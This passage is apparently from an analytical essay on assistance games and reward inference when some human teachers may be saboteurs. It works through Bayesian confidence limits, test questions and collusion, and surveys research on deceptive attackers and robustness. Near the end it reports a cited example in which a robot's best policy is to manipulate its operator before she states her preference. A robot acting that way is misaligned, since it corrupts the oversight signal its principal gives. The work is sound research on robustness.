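A literal robot is safer even when everyone is sincere. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with shared payoffs, a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human. This follows because, with a literal robot, a teacher improves on a literal human's result, and a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human. The theorem doesn't cover saboteurs, because they don't share the payoff.

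Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people who walked through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some of these people knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own. Even on this group's demonstrations, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not significant. The teaching model described only 70% of the people in this group better than the literal model did. When that mixture was simulated, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

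Odd teaching is an unreliable sign of sabotage. A robot that treated every departure from the teaching model as hostile would wrongly flag about three in ten of the people trying to help. Adding a hostile type to the model may not improve reward inference either, even if it improves predictions of behaviour. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that predicts people's actions better is worse at inferring what they want.

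### How confident one person can make the robot

The obvious fix is to give the robot a belief about whether the human is sincere as well as about the reward. In an illustrative example, two rewards, A and B, are equally likely. A sincere human signals the true reward 90% of the time, and a saboteur signals the other one 90% of the time. The robot's prior probability that the human is a saboteur is q = 0.1.

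She signals A. If A is the true reward, the chance of this signal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if B is true it is 0.18. The robot is therefore 82% confident in A. If she has sent n more signals for A than for B, the confidence is

P(A) = [(1 − q) × 9ⁿ + q] / (9ⁿ + 1).

As n grows, this approaches 1 − q, or 90%, but never exceeds it. A long run of signals for A leaves two likely explanations, a sincere person who wants A and a saboteur who is hiding B. Both predict every further signal equally well, so their odds stay at 9 to 1. This is the sign ambiguity for a single source. The robot also learns nothing about her type. It still gives sabotage a 10% chance after a million signals, so the value of q has to come from something other than her behaviour.

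The calculation changes if the type is redrawn at every signal, for example because a stranger occasionally shouts a command that the robot mistakes for its owner's. Each signal then has an independent 82% chance of being right, as with random label flips, and there is no ceiling.

| Signals from one person, all for A | Sabotage ruled out (q = 0) | Fixed type, q = 0.1 | Type redrawn each time, q = 0.1 |
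|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89.0% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | over 99.99% |

If a designer allows for hostile signals but treats each one as an independent accident, the robot will still have most of its overconfidence. Ten signals from one committed saboteur would make it almost as certain as a robot designed with no allowance for sabotage.

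After three signals, the robot with q = 0 reaches odds of 729 to 1, which favour the wrong reward if the signals come from a saboteur. Suppose acting on the right reward gains 1 and acting on the wrong one loses 50. The robot should then act at 729 to 1 but not at 9 to 1, even if the same person keeps repeating her signal.

If q is 0.5, her signals carry no information. This is the general one-half limit applied to a single person. Above 0.5, the robot does the opposite of what she signals, so a robot that is too suspicious will act against sincere people.

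### What raises the ceiling

Signals from other people raise the odds, provided that those people are independent. If three people each have a long record of signalling A, each multiplies the odds by 9, which gives 9³, or 729 to 1. The robot that ruled out sabotage reached the same odds from three signals by one person.

If the three are either all sincere or all saboteurs working together, they count as one person and the ceiling stays at 90%. Even a small chance of collusion greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. If there is a 1% chance that the three are a team of saboteurs, and otherwise each is independently a saboteur with probability 0.1, their agreement gives odds of only about 66 to 1 that they are sincere. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possible team, and adding more people who might belong to it won't reduce that doubt.

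Prior knowledge of the reward helps too. In general, when a person consistently signals A, the odds in favour of A approach

(prior odds of A) × (1 − q)/q.

If the robot already gives A a 90% chance, consistent signals for A raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. Consistent signals for B bring the odds back to even and raise the robot's suspicion of sabotage from 10% to 50%. With a stronger prior, such as 99 to 1 against wanting the furniture broken, the odds still favor A by 11 to 1 after any number of signals for B.

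A prior that protects the owner from a hostile visitor can also prevent a sincere owner with unusual wishes from convincing the robot of them. If someone sincerely wanted B, the robot with the 90% prior would never assign more than a 50% probability to her wanting it, and would end up assigning almost 50% to her being a saboteur.

### Trust earned before it is abused

The robot could also ask questions whose answers it already knows. In the illustration, a sincere human answers such a question correctly 90% of the time and a saboteur 10%. Two correct answers raise the odds that she is sincere from 9:1 to 729:1, which also raises the limit on how much she can teach the robot.

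A patient saboteur answers both test questions correctly and then lies. After three lies, the robot favours the wrong reward by about 364 to 1. Without the test questions, it would have favoured it by only about 9 to 1 after the same three lies. The test questions made the error worse because the robot's model contained only saboteurs who lie from the start.

Suppose the designer assumes that half of all saboteurs are patient. Passing tests then rules out only the impatient half, so the robot's confidence that the human is sincere never exceeds 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. Tests are more useful if she can't distinguish them from real decisions, since she must then either tell the truth when it matters or risk being caught. They also need to cover high-stakes decisions, because a saboteur loses little by being honest about where the cups go if the robot will later trust her about the gas supply.

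Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse deception of this kind when the robot knows from the start that it faces an enemy. Their main application is computer security. An attacker knows its own goal θ, the defender doesn't, and whatever one gains the other loses. The natural way to infer the goal from an action a in state s is Bayes' rule:

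new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × π(a | s, θ),

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that an attacker with goal θ would take that action. The defender doesn't know π, and the attacker can choose it to make the inference fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the defender solve a related problem, the dual game, in which it keeps one number for each possible goal and updates these numbers from the attacker's visible actions. This gives a strategy that holds up against the worst-case attacker without a guess about how the attacker behaves.

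They illustrate the value of learning during the game with a thief who chooses each night between a museum, worth 2/3 to him, and a gallery, worth 1/3. A guard in the same building halves his expected haul. If the guard relies on old records suggesting that he prefers the gallery, she guards it on both nights, and he robs the museum twice for a total of 4/3. If she instead chooses a building by coin toss on the first night, sees him at the museum and guards it on the second, his expected total is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

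However, the thief could do better by deceiving the guard. If he robs the gallery first, he expects only 1/4, but the guard then moves to the gallery and he takes the full 2/3 from the museum. His total is 11/12, so the guard's simple inference is vulnerable to the kind of deception the dual game is meant to handle. Inference is still better for her than ignoring what she sees, since tossing a coin on both nights would let him take 1.

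In simulations on random networks, attackers also gained less against this method than against a defender who relied on goals inferred from past attacks. Those inferred goals were usually wrong because the attacker's goal had changed, so the comparison mainly measures how much outdated beliefs hurt a defender.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their defender does well because an attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it has to pursue its real goal. That is less reassuring for assistance games, because a saboteur who teaches a robot the wrong reward can let the robot do the damage, whereas the thief has to enter the museum himself. Their model also assumes that the other player is certainly hostile, just as CIRL assumes the human is certainly friendly, but a household robot would need to allow for both possibilities.

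### When the robot chooses what to ask

A robot in an assistance game can actively seek evidence about the human's reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that announces its policy at the start of each episode and then watches how a human responds. In one test, the robot opens doors in a 7 × 7 maze while the human steers a cart towards rewards whose location only she knows. Each new policy gives her a different maze, and the robot learned much more from her choices in new mazes than from further demonstrations in the first one.

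They prove that if the human responds optimally and the robot can create any environment it likes, there is one environment in which her response reveals her reward completely, apart from its scale and an added constant. If a saboteur consistently acted as though she had the opposite reward, the robot would identify that reward just as precisely, because her response reveals only what she is acting for and not whether the owner wants it.

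Their algorithm for optimal humans is also fragile. After every episode, it discards all rewards under which the human's response would have been a mistake, then plans with one of those that remain. A single false response can therefore permanently eliminate the true reward. A second version uses probabilities instead and estimates the human's rationality β along with the reward. It can recover from errors, but β can't be negative, so it can't represent someone working against the robot.

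A robot that chooses its own questions creates a feedback loop, because its current estimate of the reward determines what it asks next. Suppose a delivery robot can take ten routes and asks people to compare only the three it currently rates highest. A saboteur who answers the first few questions pushes the best route down to fourth place. Even if the next 1,000 answers are all sincere, none will be about that route. If the robot spent 5% of those questions on random pairs, the missing route would appear in about ten of them. Other people could then correct the early damage, but most of those 50 questions would be about bad routes.

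The robot's actions can also change the answers it gets. *Human Control* (2023) gives an example in which an operator has one of three preferences and the robot can manipulate her before she reports it. If the robot thinks that manipulation probably shifts her report by one place, its best policy under CIRL is to manipulate her and then correct for the shift when it interprets her report. If she in fact reports accurately despite the manipulation, this correction makes the robot choose wrongly every time.

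Waiting is often the best option if it lets the robot get evidence from someone else. In the earlier example, where a wrong action loses 50 and a right one gains 1, the robot should not act when one person's word gives odds of only 9 to 1 that the action is right. If a second, independent person with a long record agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1 and the robot should act. A saboteur who only wants to stop the robot from working can exploit this caution by disagreeing with everyone.

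### Tests and theorems

In experiments on assistance tasks, hostile humans have mostly attacked the robot's behaviour during the task. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) used a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch whose position only the human knows. The robot succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person it had trained with. The researchers then trained hostile simulated humans to make it fail while still moving naturally, as judged by a network trained to recognise the original person's movements. This naturalness requirement resembles Alipanah's limit on how far hostile demonstrations may depart from honest ones.

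Many fairly natural movements made the robot fail. At the same level of naturalness, the trained attackers did more damage than eight ordinary users in virtual reality, and more than a researcher who was deliberately trying to break the robot. He and colleagues summarised vulnerability as a score, where lower is better. Retraining the robot on the failures they found reduced the score from 0.630 to 0.473 without lowering the robot's normal success rate. PALM, an existing method that trains on a range of human behaviours, scored 0.668, slightly worse than no protection. The retrained robot had an advantage, though, because the same search procedure was used to generate its training examples and to calculate its final score.

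No published theorem appears to establish how much hostile behaviour an assistance game can tolerate. The closest result, by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, gives bounds that allow the human's preferences to change in every round if the whole sequence is fixed in advance. They also prove fundamental limits on learning when the preferences can depend on what happened earlier, as they would if an adversary chose them. But the human in their model always follows an algorithm designed to help, so the bounds don't cover misleading actions.

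Their assistant has some protection because it sees the reward it earned after each round and learns separately how to respond to each human action. If someone always asked for tea when the right answer was coffee, the assistant would eventually learn from low rewards to bring coffee. A saboteur would do better to send signals unrelated to the truth, which would leave the assistant with no information but would not turn it against the owner. This protection depends on a reward reading that the saboteur can't falsify, and a robot with one would have much less need to infer the reward from people.

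For learners that only request comparisons, lower bounds do exist. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) proves that if the total corruption over T rounds grows as T^ρ, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least of order

d × max(√T, T^ρ),

where d is the number of features. With 10,000 rounds and ρ = 0.75, that is ten times the minimum for honest but noisy answers. Knowing ρ in advance doesn't help, and the bound holds even for a restricted kind of corruption that is weaker than arbitrary flips. An assistance game gives a hostile human more to work with than a list of comparisons, because she also acts in the world and can influence which situations the robot learns from.
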